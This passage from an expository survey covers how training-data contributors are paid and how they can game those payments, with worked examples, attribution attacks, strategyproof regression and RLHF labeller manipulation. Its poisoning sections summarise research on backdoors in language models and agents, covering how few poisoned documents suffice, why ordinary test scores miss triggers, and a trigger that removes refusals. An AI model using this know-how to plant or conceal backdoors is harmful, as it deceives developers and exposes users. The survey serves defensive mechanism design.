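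$$\text{honest: }\frac{2r(1-p)^2}{n},\qquad \text{invented: }-\frac{2rp(1-p)}{n}.$$

If 80% of the records are honest, an invented record loses four times as much as an honest one earns. Honest records earn by counteracting the invented ones, so when every record is honest, they earn only the small reward for reducing random error.

A payer without independent test data has to take some from the contributors, and honest reporting then cannot be the most profitable choice regardless of what the others do. *Incentivizing and Rewarding High-Quality Data via Influence Functions*, a longer treatment of the 2019 scheme, shows why with an example in which contributors observe zeros and ones. If all the others report the opposite of what they see, the test set is inverted too, and an honest contributor would earn more by doing the same.

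Honesty is still an equilibrium if everyone else is honest. For a mixture of honest and invented reports, Richardson and colleagues derive the condition under which honest records earn more:

$$p>\frac12+\frac{R_h-R_m}{2r}.$$

$R_h$ is the error that remains when the honest model predicts honest data, and $R_m$ is the corresponding error for the invented data. Real data are noisy, while invented data can be very regular, so $R_h$ can be larger than $R_m$. If $R_h-R_m$ is 0.4 times $r$, 70% of the reports must be honest. If it is larger than $r$, no honest majority is large enough.

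In this calculation, every new record changes the test set as well as the model, so invented records that follow a regular pattern also make the test easier. If the payer instead used a fixed test set with the same mixture as the training data, the model would already fit it about as well as possible, so to a first approximation neither honest nor invented records would earn anything.

Adding trusted test data helps by lowering the share that is dishonest. The 2020 chapter gives a limit on that share, below which honest reporting remains a dominant strategy, ignoring the cost of collecting data. The limit is one half when honest and invented data are equally noisy and equally influential. *Extensions of Peer Prediction Incentive Mechanisms* (Richardson, 2024) finds that using influence to filter out bad records also depends on the quality of the test set. With unlimited data, corruption in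 the test set limits how well the filter works, but with limited data the filtered records can be better than the test data.

### Why early data earn more

If the payer updates the model after every record, the influences add up exactly to the total fall in test loss. Each contributor receives their marginal contribution in the order the data arrived, without Shapley's averaging over all possible orders. In the earlier example with A and B, whoever comes first receives 10 and the other receives 6.

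This prevents some of the manipulations that work when pay is based on the Shapley value. A copy of A's dataset earns nothing because it adds nothing, and if A delivers all its data at once, splitting it among several accounts doesn't change A's total pay. But contributors with equally good data receive unequal pay, and anyone who can submit B's public data before B does takes B's reward.

Copying a single record can earn or lose money. After the reports of 9, 10 and 14 degrees, a second 9 would earn 0.75 because it would move the estimate towards the truth, while a second 14 would lose 2.06. A copy chosen at random would lose 0.29 on average.

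Later records earn less because the model has less left to learn. For many loss functions, the error due to limited data is roughly proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of records, so one more record reduces it by an amount roughly proportional to $1/n^2$. The 200th record then earns about a quarter as much as the 100th. In Richardson and colleagues' experiments with batches of 100 records, influence fell rapidly after the first few batches. Contributors therefore have a reason to deliver early, which also discourages them from spending time checking their data.

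The first payments depend on the model with which the payer starts. A payer who has no prior data can train the initial model on random records. If there are $Q$ of these and their model differs from the honest one by $r$, a record that arrives after $x$ others has an influence of about

$$\frac{2Q^2r}{(Q+x)^3}.$$

With 100 random records at the start, the first contributor earns eight times as much as the 101st.

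### Manipulation within a batch

Updating the model for each record takes too much computation, so Richardson and colleagues let the payer process records in batches. The payer can score each record by removing it from a model that includes the whole batch, or by adding it to a model trained only on earlier batches. With diminishing returns, removal makes the total payment too low and addition makes it too high. For a first batch of 100 records added to 100 random starting records, the paper's formulas imply that the total is a third of the actual fall in loss under removal and 2.67 times the fall under addition. The payer can correct this by rescaling the payments.

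Rescaling corrects the total but doesn't prevent manipulation within the batch. Suppose A and B submit their datasets in the first batch and the payer scores by addition. Each dataset scores 10, and rescaling the total to 16 gives each contributor 8. If A also submits a copy of its dataset in the same batch, all three datasets score 10, and A receives two thirds of the 16, or 10.67.

Scoring records by the effect of removing them deters copies but can reward false records that balance each other. Suppose one contributor correctly reports 10 degrees, and another also measures 10 but submits 0 and 20. The average is still 10. Removing the 0 would raise it to 15, and removing the 20 would lower it to 5. Either change would increase the squared error by 25, so each false record has an influence of 25. If the second contributor had honestly reported 10 twice, removing either report would not have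 changed the average, and both would have earned nothing.

The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes one record per contributor. Here the loss without the 0 depends on the same contributor's report of 20, so the first step of the proof fails. The payer could score all of a contributor's records together, but the contributor could then split them across accounts. A filter for extreme values would limit the gain, which grows with the square of the distance from the truth.

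### Keeping payments within a budget

Schemes that reward contributors for agreeing with one another pay in full for data that the model already has. The 2020 chapter addresses this problem with influence payments, whose total is proportional to the fall in test loss. If each unit of loss costs the payer $\beta$ in revenue, setting $\alpha=\beta$ makes the total payment equal to the increase in the model's value.

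The match is less exact if value doesn't rise steadily as the loss falls. A medical model, for instance, might be worth nothing until it is very accurate. The payer would then pay for early improvements that have no value unless the project succeeds, and Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that the payer must bear this risk.

The payments must also cover the cost of collecting data, which doesn't fall as the model improves. With a fixed $\alpha$, contributors eventually stop because the expected influence of another record is too small. Raising $\alpha$ can keep them contributing, but only up to a point. In the version where one rate covers everyone's effort, the payer makes a profit only if the highest cost per record is below the model's value divided by the number of records. For a model worth $5,000 with 10,000 records, that limit is 50 cents per record.

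Contributors can add noise to their data to protect their privacy and accept lower pay in return. The chapter assumes that nobody wants to damage the model, so its theorems do not cover poisoning.

### Paying the most influential records

Influence scores for single records are often too noisy to convert directly into money. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, therefore study a rule that pays only for high ranks. For each test item, the $k$ training records with the highest scores receive the same fixed sum. If $Z_a$ is the contributor's data, the contributor's share of all payments is

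$$c(Z_a)=\frac{1}{k|T|}\sum_{v\in T}\#\{z\in Z_a:\ z\text{ is among the top }k\text{ for }v\}.$$

They set $k$ to 100 and assumed that the payer collects data periodically. In the main image experiments, a model trained on 10,000 images already existed when contributors supplied 1,000 more. One contributor supplied 100 of these and could alter them slightly without changing the labels.

They tested two ways of choosing the alterations. The Shadow Attack assumes that the contributor can obtain similar data and knows how the payer trains the model. The contributor trains substitute models and uses them to find small changes that raise the scores. The Outlier Attack requires only query access to the existing model. It makes records harder for the model, because unusual records tend to be influential.

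In a test using MNIST handwritten digits and a logistic regression model, the contributor received 0.98% of the payments without manipulation, close to its share of the data. The Shadow Attack raised this to 4.77% and the Outlier Attack to 6.31%. The table gives the manipulation gains across the main experiments. TRAK is a faster method that is related to the influence formula and designed for neural networks.

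| Data and model | Score | Shadow Attack | Outlier Attack | Random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | Influence | 4.87 | 6.44 | 0.99 |
| MNIST, neural network | TRAK | 4.17 | 5.96 | 1.04 |
| CIFAR-10, neural network | TRAK | 2.24 | 1.85 | 1.32 |
| Small digit images, neural network | Data Shapley | 2.86 | 1.95 | not tested |
| Shakespeare, text generator | TRAK | not tested | 2.63 | not tested |

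Random changes of the same size had almost no effect on MNIST, so the gains there came from choosing the changes carefully. On CIFAR-10, random changes raised the share from 0.95% to 1.25%, over a third of the Outlier Attack's increase to 1.76%.

In a larger experiment with 60,000 images, 100 altered images raised the contributor's share from 0.09% to 1.81% with the Shadow Attack and to 0.56% with the Outlier Attack. In some tests with other dataset sizes, the share grew by a larger factor, up to 31, but the test with the largest factor started from an honest share of only 0.02%.

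Wang and colleagues also explain why changes chosen with the old model still work after the payer retrains. They prove that altering one of $n$ training records changes the influence scores of the others by an amount of order $1/n$, and that the altered record's score is about the same under the old and new models. A contributor who supplies a small part of the data can therefore predict the scores fairly well. The proof requires a loss function with a single, well-defined minimum. Neural networks generally don't have one, but the attacks also worked on neural networks in the experiments.

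### Why the theorem and the attacks are compatible

Richardson and colleagues' rule pays for the total fall in test loss, so a record's harmful effects on some test items offset its helpful effects on others. The top-$k$ rule applies to each test item separately and never deducts for harm. Suppose a record has a score of +5 for half the test items and −5 for the other half. Its net influence is zero, so a payer who rewards the total fall in loss would pay nothing. But under the top-$k$ rule, if a score of +5 is enough to reach the top 100, the record earns a payment for half the items.

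Outliers do well because the top-$k$ rule rewards positive scores without penalising negative ones. In the first-order formula, a record's score is proportional to its gradient, which tends to be large when the model predicts the record badly. Doubling the gradient doubles both the positive and the negative scores, but only the positive ones affect the payment. The contributor can therefore gain even if the altered record doesn't improve the model overall.

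The approximate score only partly explains the attacks' success, because they also worked when the payer ranked records by Data Shapley, which measures changes in test loss over many training sets. A payer could add up each record's scores over the whole test set before paying, so that positive and negative effects cancel out. But most records' net scores are small and noisy, which was the reason for paying only the top ranks.

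The theorem wouldn't guarantee honesty from these contributors even if the payer switched to exact influence. It assumes that contributors know neither the distribution nor the model, but the Shadow Attack uses knowledge of the distribution and the Outlier Attack uses the model's answers. Wang and colleagues measured shares of pay but not whether the altered images improved the model, so their results don't show how much those images would earn under a rule that pays for the fall in loss.

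Gao and colleagues later adapted both attacks to a federated learning simulation with ten contributors, where the payer scored whole updates by their effect on test performance. The Shadow Attack raised the last-place contributor to sixth, and the Outlier Attack raised it to eighth. But a contributor who started in second place fell to third with the Shadow Attack and to fifth with the Outlier Attack. This is some evidence that the gains are much less reliable when pay depends on measured performance, although averaging the updates may also have weakened the effect of individual images.

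### Possible defences

Wang and colleagues tried two simple changes to the payer's procedure. When they added cropped and distorted versions of the images to the training data, as many developers already do, the gains from the attacks ranged from 2.1 to 8.2, with no clear improvement over the original procedure. When they instead limited payment to test items that the model classified correctly, the gains ranged from 2.1 to 8.4.

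Another approach is to pay only for differences in influence that small changes in the training data could not reverse. Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, replace each score with a range that covers its values under every training distribution within a chosen distance of the actual one. If two records' ranges don't overlap, no change within that distance can reverse their order.

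The result depends on how one measures the distance. Influence formulas give great weight to features that vary little in the training data, so a small change in such a feature can change a score greatly. With the ordinary Euclidean distance, the ranges for a neural network trained on CIFAR-10 were so wide that no ranking between two records was certain. Li and colleagues instead used a distance that counts changes in low-variation features as large, which made 68.7% of the rankings certain.

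They did not test the method against contributors trying to raise their pay, and the better figure may overstate the protection. A barely visible change to an image can be large by their measure because it affects features that normally vary little. Such a change could fall outside the certified distance.

Their analysis also suggests a warning sign. A record's self-influence measures how strongly it affects the model's prediction for that same record:

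$$\mathrm{SI}(z)=\phi(z)^{\top}Q^{-1}\phi(z),$$

where $\phi(z)$ is the list of features the model assigns to the record and $Q$ describes how those features vary across the training data. Records with unusual features score highly. In a test with deliberately wrong labels, the 20% of records with the highest self-influence contained 94.1% of the wrong labels. Altered records with correct labels may be harder to find, and honest records of rare cases would also score highly.

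Some valuation methods treat the same property as a sign of value. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) studies a score that compares how often a model classifies a record correctly with and without that record in its training data. A high score means that the model had to memorise the record because it couldn't learn the answer from the other data. Such records can be useful rare cases, but sellers can also produce them by distorting ordinary images. The paper's most effective attack required no knowledge of the other data or of the payer's scoring method.

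Do and colleagues conclude from a theoretical analysis that a payer can prevent this manipulation only by accepting a less accurate model or by using a training method whose results barely depend on any single record. Such training limits the score a distorted image can get, but it also limits the scores of rare, unaltered records, which may be the ones the payer most wants to buy.

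## Poisoned data and data meant to change what a model does

People who poison training data usually want something besides the payment. They may want a rival's product to fail, or a chatbot to recommend their own. Paying by measured value discourages them only if the poison lowers the score on the payer's test, because otherwise they receive the same payment.

### Poison that lowers the score

The simplest way to poison data is to label it wrongly. In Burnat and Davidson's simulated market, one of eight contributors flipped up to half of its labels. The table shows what share of the payment it would have received without flipping labels it still received, averaged over 50 runs.

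| Payment rule | Payment as a share of the honest payment |
|---|---|
| Equal pay per record or per account | 0.98 |
| Shapley | 0.57 |
| Quotient Shapley | 0.57 |
| Beta Shapley | 0.45 |
| Banzhaf, unscaled | 0.20 |
| Leave-one-out | −0.26 |

The equal-pay rules divide up the value of the finished model, so the figure of 0.98 means the flipped labels lowered that value by only about 2%. The contributor's Shapley payment fell by 43%, which is roughly 5% of total revenue, since an honest contributor receives about an eighth. That is more than twice the loss in the model's value, and the difference went to the other seven contributors, whose payments rose by about 4%. The payment probably fell by more than the model's value because wrong labels do the most harm when there are few correct ones to outweigh them, and the Shapley value gives small training sets a lot of weight.

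Leave-one-out reduces the payment by exactly the damage to the full model, which can make a small honest payment negative. The standard error was 0.41, so the true figure could also be positive. Grouping similar records, as the quotient rule does, made no difference because nobody had copied anything.

Paying by Shapley value is therefore much better than paying by volume here, but the contributor still kept more than half of its payment, which can make careless work more profitable than honest work. Suppose A's honest payment is 8 and correct labelling costs 4 more than guessing. A would then keep 4 after honest work and 4.56 after careless work, if the careless labels had the same effect as in the experiment.

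### When poisoning is worthwhile

A contributor's payoff is the payment $p$ plus any outside benefit $b$ from how the model behaves, minus the cost $c$ of supplying the data. If $h$ stands for honest data and $m$ for poisoned data, and honest data bring no outside benefit, poisoning is the better choice when

$$b>(p_h-p_m)+(c_m-c_h).$$

Suppose A spends 5 to collect honest data and is paid 8 for it. Poisoning the data costs A another 0.1, and the changed model is worth 2 to A.

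| A's data | Payment | Outside benefit | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 8 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Poison that lowers the score, as in the label test | 4.56 | 2 | 5.1 | 1.46 |
| Poison that leaves the score unchanged | 8 | 2 | 5.1 | 4.90 |
| Poison that raises the payment by a tenth | 8.80 | 2 | 5.1 | 5.70 |

The rule rewards poisoning only in the last row, where A would choose it even without the outside benefit because 8.80 − 5.1 is more than 3. When the score is unchanged, the rule fails to deter poisoning but doesn't reward it, so A would stay honest if the changed model were worth nothing to them. The wrong labels would be worthwhile for A if the outside benefit exceeded 3.54.

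If the payer never charges contributors for negative values, it can take away at most 8, so someone with an outside benefit of 20 would poison the data under any of these rules.

### Why an ordinary test misses backdoors

A backdoor changes a model's output only when the input contains its trigger, and the payer's test items don't contain it. If the scores are the same with and without the poison, the payments are too, whether the payer uses Shapley, Banzhaf or leave-one-out. Merging accounts or valuing whole datasets doesn't help, because those rules use the same scores. The poisoned records earn nothing, but the contributor still receives full payment for the clean records submitted with them.

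A contributor can hide a slant without using a trigger if the payer's test has few or no questions on the subject. For instance, a contributor might supply texts that praise one brand of medical device. If 3 of 1,000 test questions concern such devices, the slant can lower accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points, which is easily mistaken for random variation in training. If none do, the slant doesn't reduce the contributor's pay.

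Experiments with language models confirm that a backdoor can leave ordinary test scores almost unchanged. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, compared a backdoored 6.9-billion-parameter model with its clean version on eight standard tests. The backdoored model scored higher on four, lower on three and the same on one, and no difference was larger than one percentage point.

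In another of their comparisons, a payer who valued datasets by test scores would have preferred the poisoned data to the clean data. They fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 examples, 100 of which taught it to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. This model answered 75% of the questions in an easy science test correctly, against 50% for a model fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples, and it led by 13 and 11 points on two other tests. Souly and colleagues suspect that the poisoned set helped because it was more varied. It also contained refusals that the clean set lacked, so the poison itself may not have raised the scores. The comparison covers a single poisoned model and 100 questions per test, and both fine-tuned models did worse than the original.

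### How little poisoned data is enough

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on up to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The training data included poisoned documents meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. With 250 such documents, this backdoor worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100 documents.

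The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. The same was true of a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and of the fine-tuning backdoor that removed refusals, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Paid contributors are well placed to supply poisoned examples because developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors.

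For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If a payer distributed $10 million by volume, the contributor would receive about $16 for them. Withholding that amount would deter nobody, so deterrence has to come from the threat of losing other earnings or from penalties outside the payment rule.

Behaviours more complex than producing gibberish or changing language seem to need more data. *SilentCall* (2026) studies hidden backdoors in agents, which are models that act by calling software tools. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up almost half of the data. Backdoors were common from about 1,000 examples. Here, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered rather than their share of the data.

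Planting a backdoor in an agent through its pretraining data was much harder. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), 2,500 or even 50,000 poisoned documents among 100 billion tokens had almost no effect. After all later training, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts, even when the model had 32 tries at each. With ten times the larger amount, or 0.1% of the data, the trigger worked at least once on 20% of prompts, but in only 4% of single tries. Each amount was tested in only one training run, so the results are a weak basis for a threshold, but they suggest that the figure of 250 doesn't carry over to every behaviour.

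With poison at 0.1%, the backdoor was also nearly undetectable immediately after pretraining, working on only 0.2% of prompts. The rate rose to 22.5% after the first round of fine-tuning. A payer who values pretraining data before fine-tuning could therefore test for the backdoor's behaviour and still miss it.

It is also uncertain whether the simpler backdoors survive a developer's later training. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data weakened the backdoors and in some cases almost eliminated them, but they did not test realistic safety training.

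### Measuring more than accuracy

An obvious response is to test and pay for other properties as well. Because the Shapley value is linear, the payer can value the data separately for accuracy and safety, then add the two values.

The second score can change the ranking of contributors considerably. Pejo (2026), in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, valued 4 or 20 contributors in three tasks by what they added to four properties of the joint model:

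- accuracy;
- equal treatment of two groups of people or images;
- tolerance of random noise in the input;
- resistance to inputs that an attacker has altered to cause mistakes.

With 20 contributors, the ranking by accuracy barely correlated with the other rankings (all coefficients were between −0.1 and 0.1). With four contributors, the correlations ranged from −0.39 to 0.31. Pejo concludes that the properties are largely independent and that no single score is adequate for payment.

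Noise may explain part of the independence, because the contributors' scores varied a lot between repetitions, and noisy scores correlate weakly even if the true contributions are related. But the image task shows that accuracy and the other properties can diverge sharply. As the joint model became more accurate over ten rounds, its tolerance of noise and its resistance to altered inputs fell from about 0.9 to between 0.05 and 0.3. A payer who rewarded accuracy alone would have paid in full for those rounds.

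Further tests protect only the properties they measure. A payer who suspects a slant towards a brand can add questions about that brand, but cannot test for every backdoor trigger because the possibilities are practically unlimited.

### Finding poisoned records

The payer can also examine the data instead of the model's answers. Just, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *LAVA*, proposed a valuation method that needs no model at all. It compares the training data with a trusted validation set and calculates how much "transport" would turn one into the other. Matching a training record $(x_t,y_t)$ to a validation record $(x_v,y_v)$ costs

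$$d(x_t,x_v)+c\,W\big(\mu_t(\cdot|y_t),\,\mu_v(\cdot|y_v)\big).$$

The first term is the distance between the two inputs. The second is the distance between their labels, measured by how much the group of inputs with one label differs from the group with the other, and $c$ sets its weight. The method matches the two datasets so that the total distance is as small as possible, then calculates how that total would change if a given record had slightly more weight. A record that would raise the total is suspicious. For example, a picture of a 3 with the label 7 adds a lot to the total because validation pictures that look like it have a different label.

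Scoring records by how closely they resemble the validation set can reveal a backdoor that doesn't affect test accuracy, because a visible trigger or a wrong label makes the record unusual. Just and colleagues report that their method found mislabelled, backdoored and otherwise poisoned records better than earlier valuation scores did, and many times faster. However, honest records of rare cases also differ from the validation set, and poisoned text that reads like ordinary text may not differ from it. If the score also determined payment, contributors would have a reason to imitate the validation data.

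A filter that finds most of the poison may still fail, because a small number of poisoned records can be enough. Suppose a filter did as well on poisoned documents as Li and colleagues' self-influence score did on wrong labels, catching 94.1% of them in the most suspicious fifth of the data. It would leave about 15 out of 250, far fewer than the 100 that failed to create a backdoor. But it would leave 590 out of 10,000, and 10,000 documents would still be less than 0.01% of the largest model's training text. The payer would also have to discard nearly a fifth of the honest data.

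Detecting poisoning later can still deter it if the payer holds back the money. In the numerical example, A gains 1.9 from a backdoor that leaves the score unchanged. If A would forfeit the payment of 8 on discovery, a 24% chance of discovery is enough to cancel the gain, even if A keeps the outside benefit. If the outside benefit were 20, losing the payment would not deter A even if discovery were certain, so the payer would need a deposit or a legal claim for damages. Burnat and Davidson also say that their payment rule does not cover poisoning, and refer to audits, procurement rules and legal enforcement instead.

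### Contributors who want particular predictions

Many contributors who distort their data want the model to give the answers they prefer, not to sabotage it. *Incentive Compatible Regression Learning* (Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia, 2010) mentions the fashion chain Zara, which predicts demand partly from its store managers' requests. Researchers who worked with the company believed that managers often asked for more than they needed when they expected a popular item to run short.

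Suppose a chain sends the same number of coats to three stores, whose managers want 9, 10 and 14. If the chain averages the requests, each store gets 11, but the third manager can raise the average to exactly 14 by asking for 23. If the chain uses the median, each store gets 10. Asking for 23 changes nothing, and asking for fewer than 10 could only move the result further from 14. With the median, honesty is a dominant strategy, which this literature calls strategyproofness.

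The median minimises the sum of absolute errors, while the average minimises the sum of squared errors. Dekel and colleagues prove that the difference carries over to regression models with many inputs. If each contributor cares only about the prediction for one point, minimising the absolute error is strategyproof, even against groups who coordinate their lies, but minimising the squared error is not.

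The protection reduces accuracy somewhat. In the example, the sum of squared errors is 17 with the median and 14 with the average. Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2018), in *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions*, prove that no strategyproof rule can guarantee a squared error less than twice the minimum. For a single number, the median's squared error is never more than twice the minimum, because the median is within one standard deviation of the average. It comes close to that limit when opinion is almost evenly split. If 51 people want 0 and 50 want 1, the median's squared error is 1.98 times the minimum.

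In 2004, Perote and Perote-Peña proposed a different family of rules, which fit a line through points on a plane by repeatedly taking medians. Chen, Podimata and colleagues found a mistake in the proof and gave examples in which contributors could gain by lying. They then identified three stricter conditions that make the rules safe against groups of contributors who lie together, and extended the family to any number of inputs. They also showed that a payer who minimises absolute error can give some contributors more weight, or add the usual penalty against overfitting, without losing the protection. However, small changes to the method can be unsafe. Using the 40th percentile instead of the median still works for a single number but can fail in regression.

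Contributors who care about many predictions are harder to handle. For them, Dekel and colleagues use the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, the general form of the rule in the bridge example. The payer chooses the model with the lowest total error according to the reports, and each contributor pays for the harm their reports cause the others. Suppose dissatisfaction is the squared error and converts directly into money. The third manager's honest request for 14 moves the average from 9.5 to 11. This raises the other two managers' combined error from 0.5 to 5, so the third manager pays 4.5. Adding the manager's own squared error of 9 brings the total cost to 13.5. Asking for 23 would eliminate the manager's own error but raise the payment to 40.5.

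The rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Protection against false reports | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Least absolute error | Complete, even against groups, if each contributor cares about one prediction | Squared error can be twice the minimum or more |
| VCG payments | With enough data, very probably no single contributor gains more than a tiny amount; groups still can | No loss of accuracy, but contributors have to pay |
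| Rule without payments for contributors who care about many predictions | Approximate, including against groups, but only for simple kinds of model | Absolute error up to three times the minimum |

All of these guarantees depend on the payer knowing who the contributors are. If the third manager could also submit requests for two stores that don't exist, the requests would be 9, 10, 14, 14 and 14, and the median would be 14.

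### Competitors who share data

Competing firms have another reason to lie, since each benefits if its rivals have a worse model. A firm may also be able to remove the effect of its own lie. Suppose firm A measures 9, firm B measures 11, the truth is 10, and the payer gives both firms the average. If A reports 19, the average is 15. A knows that its lie added 5 and subtracts it to get 10, while B uses 15.

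Paying by measured value can prevent this if the test is trusted. Suppose the payer pays $\alpha$ for each unit of squared error that a contributor removes, and A gains $\beta$ for each unit of squared error in B's forecast. The lie raises the squared error of the shared estimate from 0 to 25, which lowers A's leave-one-out payment by $25\alpha$ and raises its competitive benefit by $25\beta$. A is therefore better off honest if $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$.

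The Shapley payment would fall by $52.5\alpha$, because the false report also makes the estimate from A's data alone much worse. But in federated learning, A could report 9 when the payer measures A's data alone and 19 in the joint run. The payment would then fall by only $12.5\alpha$, and the payer would need to set $\alpha$ at more than twice $\beta$. No value of $\alpha$ helps if the lie affects something that matters to B's customers but isn't in the test.

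### Learning from human preferences

Developers also pay people to judge a model's answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labellers compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Labellers who want to influence the language model can misstate their preferences.

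Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with two labellers. The first cares only about detail and the second only about caution. Answer $a$ scores 1/2 on both, while answer $b$ scores 3/4 on detail and 0 on caution. Averaged over the labellers, $a$ is worth 1/2 and $b$ is worth 3/8, so the system learns to give $a$. If the first labeller pretends to dislike caution as much as they like detail, the apparent average for $a$ falls to 1/4, below $b$'s 3/8, and the system learns to give $b$ instead. The first labeller's satisfaction rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the second's falls from 1/2 to 0.

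If a method maximises the average reported reward, a single strategic labeller can, in the worst case, make the result almost arbitrarily bad by claiming an extreme preference about a property nobody actually cares about.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) relates the problem to the Borda count, a voting rule that standard preference learning implicitly follows when labellers disagree. Under this rule, an option earns a point each time a labeller ranks another option below it. Suppose two of three labellers rank four answers Y, X, Z, W and the third ranks them X, Y, Z, W. Y wins with 8 points to 7. If the third labeller moves Y to last place, Y drops to 6 and X wins. The paper's suggested remedies include voting rules that are harder to manipulate and asking labellers for more than a choice between two answers.

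Making a method strategyproof, so that no labeller can gain by misreporting, can greatly reduce how well it serves labellers overall. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ labellers, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average satisfaction in the worst case. The proof uses the classic voting theorem that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Both kinds of rule can serve almost everyone badly, however much data the payer collects.

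They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof:

1. Estimate from each labeller's comparisons how much weight that person gives to each property of an answer.
2. Work out a range of plausible values around each estimate.
3. For each property, take the median across the labellers, allowing for every value in those ranges.
4. Choose the behaviour that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

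The median ignores how extreme a report is, so exaggeration brings little. If each labeller judges $n$ pairs and there are $d$ properties, a labeller can gain at most an amount proportional to

$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

except with a small probability $\delta$. The factor $\kappa_i$ is small if the labeller's comparisons cover everything the model might learn to do, not just the best behaviour. The payer controls this by choosing the pairs.

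The guarantee also holds only if the model can vary each property independently. If more cautious answers were always longer, for example, a labeller could influence caution by misstating a preference about length. The method also assumes that each labeller's satisfaction is a weighted sum of known properties, which is a strong simplification for language models.

Ignoring logarithms, the loss in average satisfaction is at most proportional to

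$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where the second term also depends on how well the comparisons cover the best behaviour. The first term is the cost of using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks as the number of labellers grows. The second comes from estimation errors and grows with the number of labellers. Going from 10 to 40 labellers halves the first term, but each labeller then has to judge 16 times as many pairs to keep the second from growing.

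The median also discards strong preferences that only a few people hold. This stops a lone labeller from swaying the result with an invented preference. But if one labeller in ten is blind and needs answers that work with a screen reader, and the others don't care, the median weight on that property is zero.

Part of the problem is that RLHF infers the strength of a preference from how consistently a labeller chooses one answer over another. In the standard model, a labeller who slightly prefers an answer chooses it a little more than half the time, and one who strongly prefers it chooses it almost always. Labellers can therefore exaggerate a preference by choosing the answer they favour more often than they otherwise would. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) considers the limit in which every labeller always chooses the preferred answer, so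 that the labels show only the direction of a preference. In that limit, RLHF approaches a strategyproof voting rule, but the system no longer learns how strong the labellers' preferences are.

Another approach uses payments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes VCG-style rules for fine-tuning, in which people with different aims for the model pay according to their effect on it. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments often impractical. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) instead considers paid workers who give feedback repeatedly. It seeks a rule that gives honest workers more influence or pay over the whole period than they could get by misreporting, while the platform's average loss from imperfect feedback shrinks towards zero. Such a rule suits workers who care about their pay or standing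 on the platform, but someone who would gain a lot outside it from a single change to the model could still accept losing both.

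## Paying for agreement with other contributors' data

Most of the payment rules described so far need a test set that the payer can trust. A payer without one can still compare contributors' data. If several people honestly measure the same thing, each person's data help to predict the others', while invented data usually don't. Peer prediction rules therefore pay contributors more the better their data predict what the others submit.

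Chen, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Dataset Valuation by Pointwise Mutual Information*, show that if the payer rewards each dataset only for how certain it makes the model, contributors can ignore their real data and submit whatever invented dataset makes the model most certain, such as a thousand identical readings. Comparing each dataset with other people's data provides a check that the contributor doesn't control.

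Peer prediction rewards data for being believable, whether or not it adds anything new. Two honest contributors with identical data receive a high payment for agreeing, though they would earn nothing under leave-one-out.

### Measuring shared information

Chen, Shen and Zheng (2020), in *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction*, apply the idea to whole datasets. Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown facts that the data are about. The payer starts with a prior $p(\theta)$, which gives the probability of each possibility before seeing any data, and can calculate the updated probabilities $p(\theta|D)$ for any dataset $D$. The pointwise mutual information of two datasets is then

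$$\mathrm{PMI}(D_1,D_2)=\sum_{\theta}\frac{p(\theta|D_1)\,p(\theta|D_2)}{p(\theta)}.$$

Here, the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of two datasets is how many times more likely they are to occur together than if they were unrelated. A contributor's score is the logarithm of the PMI between their dataset and everyone else's combined.

Suppose a machine is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and A and B each run one test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. If both report a fault, the PMI is (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2)/0.5 = 1.36, and the score is 0.31. If they disagree, the PMI is 0.64 and the score is −0.45. When both are honest, their reports agree 68% of the time, so A expects a score of 0.07. If A reports the opposite of the test result while B stays honest, their reports agree 32% of the time, and A expects −0.21.

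Honesty is the best choice in general because the score can be written as

$$\log \mathrm{PMI}(d,t)=\log p(t|d)-\log p(t),$$

where $d$ is the contributor's report and $t$ is the others' data. The contributor cannot affect the second term. The first is the logarithm of the probability that the report implied for the data the others actually submitted. The report therefore works as a forecast, and a logarithmic score is highest on average for the forecast the contributor really believes. Reporting $d'$ instead of $d$ costs an expected

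$$\sum_t p(t|d)\log\frac{p(t|d)}{p(t|d')},$$

which is never negative. In the example it is 0.27, the difference between 0.07 and −0.21. The same result follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. It states that altering data without any new information cannot make them more informative about something else.

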